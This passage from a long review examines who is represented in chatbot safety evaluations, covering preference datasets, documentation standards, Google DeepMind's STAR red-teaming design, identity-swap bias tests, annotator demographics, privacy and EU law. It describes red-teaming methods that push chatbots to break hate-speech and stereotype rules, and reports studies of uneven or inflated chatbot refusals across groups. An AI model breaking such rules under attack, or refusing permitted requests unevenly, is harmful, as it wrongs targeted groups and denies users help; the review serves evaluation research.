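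Neither project went far beyond English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons between replies, 66% of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so an analyst can compare their reactions, which is hard to do with PRISM. Zhang and colleagues call a subset of 2,215 people "balanced", meaning matched on age, gender and ethnicity. They reserve "representative" for a separate survey of 15,000 people that they also matched on education and region, so the PRISM samples described as representative would count only as balanced by their standard.

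That survey found a problem that better recruitment cannot solve, which is that models' replies vary too little to capture what raters prefer. Zhang and colleagues showed people replies that reflected different values, such as a religious and a secular answer to someone grieving, and asked which they preferred. Preferences varied widely within every country, but when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their replies matched only 41% of the preferences. Only 15% of sets of four replies generated in the usual way included one that reflected traditional values. If a religious rater has four secular condolences to choose from, researchers can't tell from the choice what the rater wanted. When the researchers told a model to write four replies reflecting diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. The problem is less serious for harm labels, since a rater can mark all four replies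 harmful, but a project that only asks for the best of four would not record that all four were harmful.

Other researchers can reuse labels like these. *PALMs* (2026) used Community Alignment's data to train a separate model for each of the five countries, which was possible only because Meta had recorded where each person lived. But the paper first translated everything into English, losing some of the benefit of collecting data in several languages.

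Most of these projects still recruit through a single platform. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a position paper on disagreement between annotators, recommends borrowing methods from survey research, such as defining the target population, setting quotas for its groups, and recruiting through several channels to reach people one channel would miss. For disabled people, that could mean recruiting through a charity or a support group as well as a crowdwork site.

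### What the documentation standards ask for

Recruitment helps later users of a dataset only if the team records what it did, and three proposals set out how to do this. Bender and Friedman's data statements include a full version to accompany a new dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words for every later paper that uses it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) follows the practice in electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics. It also cites clinical trials, in which a lack of diversity led to drugs that were less effective or more dangerous for some groups. American regulators eventually promoted the release of trial results by subgroup. Díaz and colleagues wrote CrowdWorkSheets specifically for projects that pay crowdworkers to label data.

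| Proposal | Questions about people | Questions about sampling and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Friedman | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of writers and raters; number of writers; any speech disorders; raters' training | Why the team chose these texts; language variety; time, place and intended audience |
| Gebru and colleagues | Which subpopulations the dataset identifies and their distribution; consent; whether anyone could identify individuals | What larger set the sample comes from; whether it is representative, and how the team checked |
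| Díaz and colleagues | Raters' demographic totals; whether affected communities are in the pool; pay; risks to raters | Exact instructions; patterns of disagreement; how individual ratings became final labels |

The three proposals overlap less than one might expect. Bender and Friedman are the most specific about writers, while Díaz and colleagues barely cover them. Only Gebru and colleagues come close to asking for each group's share of the conversations, which is needed for the harm-rate formula. None has a standard field for disability, apart from speech disorders, and only Gebru and colleagues mention sexual orientation, as an example of sensitive data. The question about affected communities is probably the best safeguard against such omissions, because a team must identify those communities to answer it.

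McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, expanded the data statement to 17 elements after work with Deaf and Indigenous communities. They tell teams to consult communities early about which demographic categories to use, and to say explicitly when information is missing. Kirk and colleagues, for example, write in PRISM's data statement that they don't know which varieties of English their participants used. A sentence like this keeps readers from assuming coverage that isn't there. The audit of 1,603 papers showed that few teams supply anything close to the full list.

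### Whether a few recruits can speak for a group

Three deaf testers don't represent deaf people in general. Critics conclude that recruiting by identity is tokenism, and that a table of participants' demographics makes an evaluation seem more authoritative than it is.

How many people a team needs from a group depends on what it wants to learn. One person is enough to show that a failure exists. If a chatbot tells a deaf tester to phone a helpline, that is a real fault, whatever other deaf people might think of the chatbot. But the critics are right that the team needs many more deaf testers to say how often the chatbot fails deaf users. PRISM's 21 non-binary participants can't provide a reliable rate for non-binary people, and Kirk and colleagues say they have too few people to study most combinations of identities.

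Recording who participants are does not require treating a group as having one opinion. In PRISM, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked nearly the same question, whether God exists, and Kirk and colleagues found that individual preferences still differed within clusters of similar questions like this one. Publishing each person's ratings, as they did, lets readers see disagreement within groups as well as between them. HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, at first included only the average of up to five annotators' scores. The individual scores were added later, a change that *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* presents as a good example.

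Díaz and colleagues also accept the criticism that relevant experience does not always follow demographic lines. They cite a study of tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which annotators with ties to the community read the posts very differently from trained social work graduate students. In their hypothetical project on toxic tweets, the team first screens for people with direct experience of online harassment, then selects by gender and age. This answers the charge of tokenism well, but it makes demographic records less central than they are in the rest of the argument. If experience of harassment is what improves the labels, a team should ask about it directly, and PRISM's long list of demographic questions does not include it.

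## The case for writing group coverage into the test

Recruiting deaf testers does not guarantee that anyone will test how a chatbot talks about deaf people, because testers who can choose their own subject may spend the whole session on something else, such as recipes or bomb-making. Supporters of coverage by design therefore want developers to decide in advance which groups and harms an evaluation will cover, and to assign conversations to each. PRISM gives this approach some support, since its instructions seemed to shape the topics at least as much as the participants' backgrounds did.

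Weidinger and colleagues argue that red teamers with open-ended instructions drift towards familiar or easy attacks, especially if their pay rewards harms that are easy to spot. Hiring more of them is expensive and may only produce more of the same attacks. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and then ran simulated attacks with varied instructions. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions affected the attacks' success rate nearly as much as changing the chatbot under attack. They call risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery". Their attackers were language models, so the size of the effect on human red teamers is still unknown. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a red team's make-up and instructions among the things that affect which risks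 it covers.

If that is right, an exercise that did not test for harm to a group provides no evidence that the group is safe.

### How STAR assigned groups to testers and raters

STAR, which Google DeepMind ran in January 2024, is the most developed example of this approach. Its 225 red teamers held 8,360 dialogues with a proprietary chatbot, averaging about 16 turns each. Software wrote separate instructions for each dialogue by filling in a template with random values. The instructions covered up to five things:

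- a rule from the chatbot's safety policy to break, such as the ban on promoting hatred
- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- a use case to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the red teamer chose before starting
- for the rules on hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, a group to turn the chatbot against.

There were 15 possible groups: four defined by race or ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white), three by gender (female, male and non-binary), and eight by both (each race or ethnicity paired with female or male).

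Two raters then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and explained their answers. Black women normally rated the dialogues that targeted Black women, and medical professionals and fact-checkers rated the dialogues in their own fields. If the two ratings were at least two points apart, an arbitrator matched in the same way read both explanations and gave a third rating.

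Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators usually agreed partly with each rater instead of picking a side. Many disagreements were about what the rule meant. For example, raters differed on whether a chatbot "promotes" a stereotype when it writes a story in which a character holds one. Matching raters by race or gender does not settle such questions. Overall agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for yes or no. The evidence for arbitration comes from reading the explanations, without a comparison to a simple majority vote.

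### Who took part

STAR had 313 participants, all US residents. At least 198 worked as both red teamers and raters, though nobody saw the same dialogue twice.

| Attribute | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Gender | 56.2% female, 29.7% male, 1.0% transgender male, 1.9% non-binary, 0.6% preferred not to say |
| Ethnicity (several answers possible) | 55.3% white, 24.3% Black, 12.8% Hispanic, 7.3% Asian, 2.6% American Indian or Alaska Native, 0.3% Pacific Islander, 5.4% preferred not to say |
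| Disability (several answers possible) | 45.7% none, 36.7% mental, 32.6% anxiety, 21.4% physical or sensory, 16.3% depression, 16.0% cognition, 12.5% vision, 8.6% mobility, 3.8% self-care, 3.5% communication, 2.9% hearing |
| Age | 14.4% 18–24, 36.7% 25–34, 21.7% 35–44, 12.5% 45–54, 2.9% 55–64, 1.0% 65 or over, 0.3% preferred not to say |
| Religion | 43.5% Christian, 17.9% atheist or agnostic, 1.6% Jewish, 1.3% Muslim, 1.0% Buddhist, 1.0% Hindu, 15.0% other, 8.3% preferred not to say |

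Every attribute is unknown for another 10.5% of participants. The figures combine red teamers and raters, so unlike LaMDA's tables, they can't show how the two groups differ. They also omit sexual orientation.

About 44% of STAR's participants reported some disability, compared with 8% in Anthropic's survey. Much of the gap is probably because STAR counted anxiety and depression. Nine participants reported a hearing disability, but STAR did not instruct anyone to target deaf people, or disabled people of any kind, and did not match raters by disability. KoSBI, by contrast, had many sentences about disabled people but only one disabled rater.

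### How the instructions changed the topics

Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR's topics with those of three other collections: Anthropic's red-teaming dataset; dialogues from a three-day public contest at the 2023 DEFCON hacker conference, where visitors attacked eight models; and real conversations that users of a proprietary chatbot had flagged for undesired behaviour. They took up to 4,000 dialogues from each source, placed them on a map where similar dialogues lie close together, and divided the map into 20 clusters. The table below combines some of those clusters.

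| Topic | STAR | Anthropic | DEFCON | Flagged real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, racism, demographic hate | 51% | 15% | 7% | 6% |
| Medical and wellness | 14% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Crime and malicious acts | 4% | 36% | 8% | 2% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | under 1% | 3% | 25% | 3% |
| Refusals and AI training | under 1% | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 30% |
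| Software and image analysis | 0% | under 1% | under 1% | 13% |

The instructions worked, in that half of STAR's dialogues were about the subjects its designers had chosen. Weidinger and colleagues also conclude that open-ended instructions do not produce broader coverage than detailed ones. That is fair, but the counts don't show that detailed instructions produce broader coverage either. The three largest clusters hold 56% of STAR's dialogues, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEFCON's. STAR was about as concentrated as Anthropic's dataset, but its designers chose which subjects it would concentrate on.

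None of the red-teaming collections fully overlapped with the flagged real conversations. The three most common clusters in those conversations (advice, software and refusals) account for 55% of them but only 2% of STAR. Some of this gap has little to do with safety, because users also flag a chatbot for writing bad code. The advice cluster is more worrying, because a deaf man's question about chest pain would probably fall there. The flagged conversations also miss some harms, because they include only problems that a user noticed and chose to report.

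In the hate speech and stereotype dialogues, STAR spread its attacks fairly evenly over the target groups. The exceptions were non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers could not recruit enough people from these groups.

### What STAR found about raters, attackers and combined groups

To test whether matching mattered, Weidinger and colleagues gave some dialogues to out-group raters. In-group raters judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases and out-group raters in 41%, a statistically significant difference. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 17% of the dialogues had both kinds of rater, so the comparison is mostly between ratings of different dialogues.

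The combined figure for out-group raters is unreliable. Weidinger and colleagues put it at 30% in their text but at 39% and 38% in two tables, while their out-group rates for the separate rules are all 40% or 41%. A combined rate is a weighted average of the rates for the two rules, so it can't be lower than both. The separate figures agree across the paper to within a percentage point, and they also show that the effect is mainly about hate speech.

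The raters' explanations suggest that the two groups looked for somewhat different things. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Out-group raters more often objected when the chatbot left a user's offensive remark unchallenged, and more often mentioned a disclaimer or refusal when they judged a reply acceptable.

Attackers' success did not clearly depend on whether they belonged to the group they were assigned. STAR gave half of the attacks on each group to members of that group and half to non-members. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of dialogues and non-members in 29%. Counting any broken rule, the figures were 41% and 35%, and neither difference was significant. This supports the case for coverage by design, because it suggests a developer can assign attacks on a group to whoever is available. But Weidinger and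 colleagues had also hoped that members would write more realistic attacks, using stereotypes they encounter themselves, and success rates don't measure how realistic the attacks were.

STAR's results for combined groups are harder to get any other way. Suppose a chatbot produces stereotypes in 30% of dialogues about Asian women and white men, and in 10% of dialogues about Asian men and white women. If the four groups have equal numbers of dialogues, the rate is 20% for women, men, Asian people and white people. A developer who checked race and gender separately would find no difference between groups.

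STAR found no significant differences between races or between genders, but a statistical model that included combinations of race and gender fitted the data significantly better, for both hate speech and stereotypes. Further exploration suggested that the chatbot did worse on some groups of non-white women but not on others. Diverse testers who chose their own subjects would reveal this pattern only if they happened to write enough dialogues about each combination.

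### Test sets that swap identity terms

A developer can also choose which groups a test covers without hiring attackers. Developers usually write a prompt with a gap, fill it with different identity terms, and compare the replies. For the retirement speech, the prompt might ask for jokes about a colleague who is deaf, then one who is Scottish, then one who is left-handed. Only the identity changes, so if the jokes are consistently crueller in one version, the identity term is the cause. The prompts are easy to reuse on every new model, and they can cover groups that nobody managed to recruit.

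Researchers have built such sets in several ways. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from 1,508 combinations of a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group, and uses software to write pairs of prompts for each. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) varies age, gender and whether a person is US-born or an immigrant, which gives eight versions of every prompt. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) changes which groups hateful requests target, including intersectional groups, to see whether chatbots refuse more readily when some groups are targeted. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that tests that name groups can reveal uneven protection that an overall score hides.

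The wording of the prompts can distort the results. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) found that small changes that kept a prompt's meaning could alter the measured bias considerably. It recommends more varied prompts and more human involvement, as in HateCheck, a test for hate speech classifiers. HateCheck's creators drew on interviews with experts to define 29 abilities and wrote a set of cases for each. Rewording doesn't always matter, though. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reworded a test in which models rate places on questions such as how smart the residents are, and neither of two recent closed models showed less bias under the original wording. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, had almost no measured bias because it rated nearly every place about 5 on a scale that ran to 9.9. That may be the right response to an unreasonable question, but it is weak evidence of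 how the model treats people in an ordinary conversation.

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) tested that connection directly. It measured gender bias about occupations in seven models, using three fixed tests and three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for English learners. The least biased model on the fixed tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict. The models are now old and the study covers one kind of bias, so it doesn't show that every fixed test fails. It does support STAR's decision to name a use case as well as a group. But the realistic tasks didn't agree with each other either, so results from one use case can't be assumed to hold for others.

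### Harms that a list of groups leaves out

A test made from a list of harms can't detect a harm missing from it. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023) reviewed 77 papers that propose bias tests and concluded that, together, the tests underestimate the extent of harm. Many also contained unstated assumptions about language and culture. *Red teaming LLMs as socio-technical practice* studied people who build red-teaming datasets and found that their ideas of risk led them to overlook context and the particular user. Adding more identity terms to the same prompts would not fix this, because a set of prompts about retirement speeches could mention every disability and still include no questions about chest pain.

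Identity terms also work badly for harms that depend on who is writing. The deaf man's question about his chest contains no identity term to swap. Adding "I am deaf" to the prompt would test a different conversation, in which the chatbot has the information it needs to avoid the mistake.

*Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI changed users' names to test whether the chatbot responds differently when a name suggests a different gender or ethnicity. OpenAI also lists a "first-person fairness" evaluation in its system card (the safety document published with a model) for GPT-5.6. The ChatGPT study covers 66 tasks, but mainly in English, with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. OpenAI acknowledges that not everyone shares their name. Changing names also can't show whether the chatbot treats deaf users differently, because a name doesn't indicate deafness.

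People's identities can also show in how they write. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) gave two open models the same tasks, sometimes with a statement that the user was Black and sometimes with the instruction rewritten in African American English. The statement increased refusals, whereas the dialect reduced them almost to zero. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect prompts with a language model's help instead of collecting them from native speakers, so the results may not carry over to real users. Still, a test that used only the statement would have overstated refusals and missed the less filtered answers that came with the dialect.

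Adding details about the user to the prompt helps only partly. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about a user to requests for health and financial advice. They chose either the facts people said they would be most likely to disclose or those professionals considered most relevant to safe advice. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the safety scores from a judge who knew the user's circumstances and one who did not. A developer who wants to cover this kind of harm has to write a user profile for the judge as well as a prompt for the chatbot. Simulated users with such profiles can reveal differences, as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found for mental health, but someone still has to know which circumstances to include.

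### What it costs to cover more groups

Critics of coverage by design point out that there are too many groups to test. STAR took 3,236 paid hours, or about 23 minutes per dialogue including the rating. Its random instructions kept the hours down, because one dialogue can count towards the results for a rule, a use case and a group at once. Weidinger and colleagues say the extra detail comes at no extra cost, which is true if the analyst looks at one attribute at a time.

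Testing combinations of groups costs much more. STAR used eight combinations of race and gender. Adding disability (yes or no) and three age bands would make 48. Testing a single rule with 100 dialogues per combination would take 4,800 dialogues and, at STAR's pace, about 1,860 paid hours. Red teamers also have to keep all of this in mind while they write, which Weidinger and colleagues say is why they left out disability, age, religion and sexual orientation.

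STAR was therefore affordable partly because it tested one language, hired in one country and targeted only race and gender. A team could adapt the method, for instance by replacing race with caste, but would then have to recruit raters from different castes. STAR's omissions are at least easy to see. A reader can tell that nobody set out to test how the chatbot treats disabled people, whereas the topic labels on Anthropic's attacks don't show which groups the workers targeted.

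A test that specifies a group still has to recruit members of that group. STAR's software could have assigned any number of attacks on non-binary people, but the design relied on non-binary participants to rate the results, and only six of the 313 participants were non-binary.

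## The case that demographic labels explain too little and cost too much to collect

STAR could match raters to the group under attack only because its participants had told Google DeepMind their race and gender. Some critics think researchers should rely less on demographic questions. They usually argue that a rater's group poorly predicts how they will judge a conversation, and that a record of someone's disability, sexual orientation or ethnicity can hurt them if it leaks, especially when it is attached to what they told a chatbot.

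The claim that demographic labels predict judgements poorly is independent of the claim that they threaten privacy. Even labels that predicted every judgement perfectly would be dangerous to store. The first claim is mainly about raters, while privacy matters most for writers, whose conversations can be intimate.

### Group averages and individual raters

Inferring something about an individual from a group's average is an example of the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic case in 1950. US states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates because immigrants tended to settle where literacy was already high, yet immigrants were less literate on average than people born in the country. A safety team would make a similar mistake if it learned that women flag more harassment than men on average and concluded that a particular woman would flag a particular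 message.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much group labels help a model predict individual raters' judgments. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings that 5,002 Americans had given to social media comments. Their basic model had a separate component for each rater, trained on that person's own ratings. A second version added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. A third version kept the shared components, but with people shuffled into groups at random.

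The real groups were no better than the random ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect, predictions for women scored 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. For men the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. None of the differences between models was statistically significant for any group.

This was a hard test for demographic labels because the model had already seen how each person rated other comments. The comments also covered all kinds of toxicity, and Orlikowski and colleagues would expect labels to help more when comments are about the raters' own groups.

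Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, therefore also tried to predict the ratings of people whose ratings were not used in training. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B on data drawn from 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people across five tasks, including judging the safety of chatbot conversations from DICES. Some versions of the model received only the text, some also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and some received an ID number for the rater.

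For familiar raters, the four attributes improved the predictions, but the ID number improved them much more, and using both was no better than using the ID number alone. For new raters, the attributes made almost no difference on any task.

When the researchers checked why the attributes had helped with familiar raters, they found that nearly all of the gain came from people whose combination of four attributes was unique in the test data. If only one rater was, say, a Hispanic man in his early forties with a master's degree, the model could use that description to identify him as someone whose rating habits it had already learned. The attributes brought no consistent gain for people with common combinations.

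In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much of the disagreement about the same item lines up with any one demographic attribute, instead of training a model to predict ratings. The highest figure in their three datasets was 6.2%, and the highest in DICES was 1.7%. Raters overall agreed 63% to 71% of the time. Two raters from the same group agreed barely more often than two from different groups, with a largest gap of 3.1 percentage points.

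A group label may also matter for some texts and not others. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed ratings of harmful language while allowing each rater to be generally strict or lenient. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. In one of them, however, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. Their method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it can't rule out modest differences between groups. Across their analyses, raters' attitudes, such as whether they consider hate speech a problem, played a strong role.

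These studies are good evidence against using demographics to predict what a person would say, as a developer does when it prompts a model to judge a reply "as a Black woman" instead of asking one. They are weaker evidence against recruiting Black women, who can give their own judgements without a model having to predict them.

### Asking raters how their own position matters

If a fixed label is too crude, researchers could ask raters which parts of their background affected each judgement. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) call this "reflexive annotating" in *Label from Somewhere*. They tried it with 30 crowdworkers and later interviewed five of them.

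The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability and how each had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a luxury skin cream. Finally, they highlighted passages they considered fair or unfair, tagged each with the aspects of their identity that seemed relevant, and explained the connection.

The part of a worker's identity that mattered depended on the text. One Black woman tagged her gender when she objected to the job advertisement's mention of a male-dominated executive team, but her ethnicity when she objected to the skin cream's promise of "fairness". A demographic table would list her gender and ethnicity for both judgements, without showing which one she tagged for each. Another worker rated the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection noticed that its demand for native English speakers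 would exclude fluent bilingual applicants.

Applied to chatbots, the method might let a deaf rater explain that deafness shaped their judgement of the retirement speech but not of the tax advice. But Arzberger and colleagues haven't shown that it produces better safety labels. They had no comparison group, and asking workers to think about identity first may have led the workers to give it more weight. Some tags were also unreliable. One worker criticised the skin cream advertisement for excluding people on low incomes but tagged the passage "gender".

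It is also slow. Participants took 32 minutes on average for two texts. At that pace, having two raters judge each of STAR's 8,360 dialogues would take about 4,500 hours, more than STAR's red teamers and raters spent on all their work. The actual total would be lower, because a rater who judged many dialogues would need the introduction only once.

More seriously, reflexive annotating makes the privacy problem worse. The workers wrote about discrimination, mental illness and dissatisfaction with their own skin. Some found this upsetting, some wrote as little as possible, and one was uncomfortable until she was reassured that Prolific would not share her data. Replacing tick-boxes with personal stories gives researchers more information about the workers' judgements, but also much more sensitive data to protect.

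### What a record of identity can expose

The name-tag effect that Orlikowski and colleagues found also suggests a privacy risk. If four ordinary attributes are enough for a model to single out one rater, they may also be enough for a colleague or relative who finds the dataset to recognise that person. Conversations make this easier. Suppose a gay teacher in a small town asks a chatbot how to come out to his parents. Even if the chat log contains no names, adding his age, ethnicity and disability to the file could be enough for a neighbour to recognise him.

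Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe how people can be harmed when their demographic data is exposed. Employers, advertisers and sellers can use the data to discriminate. Governments can request it from companies, and officials can use ordinary facts such as country of birth and spoken language to help infer who lacks immigration papers. Removing names doesn't reliably prevent re-identification.

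People who know about these risks may stop sharing personal information. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had passed their HIV status to analytics companies, far fewer of them disclosed it. The same reaction would distort a chatbot dataset, because the people most at risk from disclosure would be the most likely to skip demographic questions or avoid related subjects.

Andrus and Villeneuve also worry that data collected for one purpose will be used for another. Their example is a US government tool built to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, officials began using it to decide who could leave prison for home confinement during the pandemic. Disability data collected to check a chatbot for bias could likewise be used to decide which advertisements customers see.

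Anthropic ran its red-team survey anonymously, which avoided much of this danger but meant it could not match answers to attacks. Many companies avoid the danger by not asking. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness, most of them at technology companies, for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020). Nearly all companies that collected their own data had users' gender and age. Few had race, except in employment, healthcare and some financial services. One product manager said that at every assessment, people asked where the race data was.

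The interviews predate ChatGPT, but the incentives that interviewees described still exist. Legal teams asked whether the data was strictly needed, which made it hard to justify collecting it for a fairness test that might find nothing. Companies were also reluctant to infer users' race from other data, partly because users might have a legal right to see the inferred race.

### The European rules, before and after July 2026

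European law makes roughly the same distinction as these companies did. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Disability normally counts as health data, but age and gender are not on the list. An organisation may process special category data only under an exception, such as the person's explicit consent.

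Consent works reasonably well for a project like PRISM, whose participants signed up for a study and knew what they were being asked. Consent is harder to get for a company that wants to know whether its chatbot gives disabled customers worse advice, because most customers came for the advice and have never told the company whether they are disabled.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also let providers process special categories of personal data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Ordinary chatbots are not usually high-risk, so the provision did little for chatbot safety.

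The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the permission to companies that provide or use any AI system or model. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission had also proposed to relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but lawmakers restored the stricter test, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In January, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping the stricter test, the National Law Review reported.

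The bias in question must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A chatbot that sends deaf people with chest pain to a telephone helpline would seem to qualify. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows six further conditions in the new Article 4a:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
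- The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The company records why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

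These conditions suit an internal audit but not a public dataset, because a company that relies on Article 4a can't pass the identity data to outside researchers, and nobody can recheck the result after the data is deleted. Publishing a dataset like PRISM, which links profiles to conversations, will still require another legal basis, most likely consent. The article also explicitly creates no obligation to test these other systems for bias, so a chatbot company may look for a gap between groups but doesn't have to.

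The omnibus amended the AI Act but did not change the GDPR's list of special categories. A separate proposal on data and privacy rules was still in the legislative process on 2 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Varying the name instead of asking the user

OpenAI's name-changing study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), shows how much a company can learn about fairness without asking users for demographic information. It used names that ChatGPT already had, either because users had typed them into a profile or because the memory feature had saved them from earlier chats. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

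The researchers took the opening messages of real chats and had the chatbot answer each one several times, with a different name for the user each time. They used only opening messages because a different first reply could have changed what the user wrote next. A second model, GPT-4o, then compared pairs of replies without being told which name went with which reply. It judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would express a harmful stereotype and, if so, which reply would have to go to the woman.

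Chatbots give varied answers even to the same person, so some pairs look like stereotypes by accident. One user asked for project ideas in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of random pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter will do the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

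net stereotype rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

In the ECE example, the result is zero. If women's names got the education answer 60% of the time and men's names 40%, stereotyped pairs would make up 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the total and reversed pairs 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, for a net rate of 20%.

The main data were 1.1 million English messages from paying ChatGPT users, sorted into tasks such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. To protect the users, OpenAI removed identifying details and had GPT-4o read the messages, while the researchers worked with totals and general descriptions. Every example the researchers published or showed to human raters came from the public WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M logs. Software still processed private conversations, but nobody had to declare a gender or ethnicity.

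Measured bias was small. Across the six OpenAI models, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes in a random sample of chats was below 0.1%. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where it exceeded 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models averaged below 1% on every task. Before the final stage of training, which rewards preferred replies, the rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher. In GPT-4o's ratings, the quality of replies did not differ significantly by gender or race.

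Stereotypes about race were generally rarer than those about gender, but that result is less certain because GPT-4o's scores matched human judgments less closely for race. The researchers asked people from both groups in each comparison to judge some of the same kinds of pairs. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the human averages was 0.86 for gender (1 is a perfect match), 0.75 for Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. In that last comparison, GPT-4o's score and the human average matched in direction only 42% of the time.

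The study isolates the effect of a name by holding the message constant, but real groups also differ in what they ask and how they write. If women asked questions that drew more bad advice, the study would still find no disadvantage for them as long as men who asked the same questions got the same bad advice. The net rate therefore can't be used as a group's harm rate.

Names can also help estimate a group's share of users. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted users' first names into typically masculine and typically feminine ones. Among users whose names they could classify, the feminine share rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. An analyst could use such an estimate to reweight a test sample that has too many men. Misclassified names matter less for this estimate than for a record of each user's gender, because errors in opposite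 directions partly cancel out.

But a name doesn't show whether someone is deaf, depressed, gay or non-binary, and it is an uneven guide to ethnicity and religion. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a common US method that combines surname and postcode, but it relies on six census categories, one of which groups Asian Americans with Pacific Islanders. A company that switches to names to protect privacy therefore ends up with even cruder labels than the ones critics already consider too crude.

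### Why a small share of the variation can matter

Defenders of demographic records can accept the figures showing that demographics predict individual ratings weakly and still want the records, because safety evaluations usually measure averages. Suppose two groups of raters judge the same reply, and 30% of one group and 20% of the other call it harmful. The best guess for any rater in either group is "harmless", so knowing a rater's group doesn't change the guess. But the measured harm rate is 30% if the team recruits only from the first group and 20% if it recruits only from the second.

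The share of variation that the groups explain is also tiny in this example. For a group with share w of the raters, a gap of d between the two rates, and an overall rate of p:

share of variation explained = w(1 − w)d² / p(1 − p)

With w = 0.5, d = 0.1 and p = 0.25, this is 0.0025 / 0.1875, or 1.3%, which is below the 1.7% maximum that Wang and colleagues give for DICES. Their figure is therefore consistent with a gap of about ten points, and researchers have found differences between some groups of DICES raters.

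Under the formula, group membership explains even less of the variation when the group is small. If the stricter group makes up 8% of the raters and the gap is still ten points, membership explains less than half a percent of the variation. A researcher who drops every attribute that explains little will tend to drop disability and minority sexual orientations first, just because few raters belong to those groups.

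Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they had language models predict ratings with and without demographic profiles. For individual raters, the profiles barely changed the accuracy of prompted models (59% either way) and slightly lowered the accuracy of trained models. But when the researchers averaged the predictions over all the raters of an item, the profiles cut the prompted models' squared error by about a third. Averaging tends to cancel out personal quirks but preserves tendencies that a group shares.

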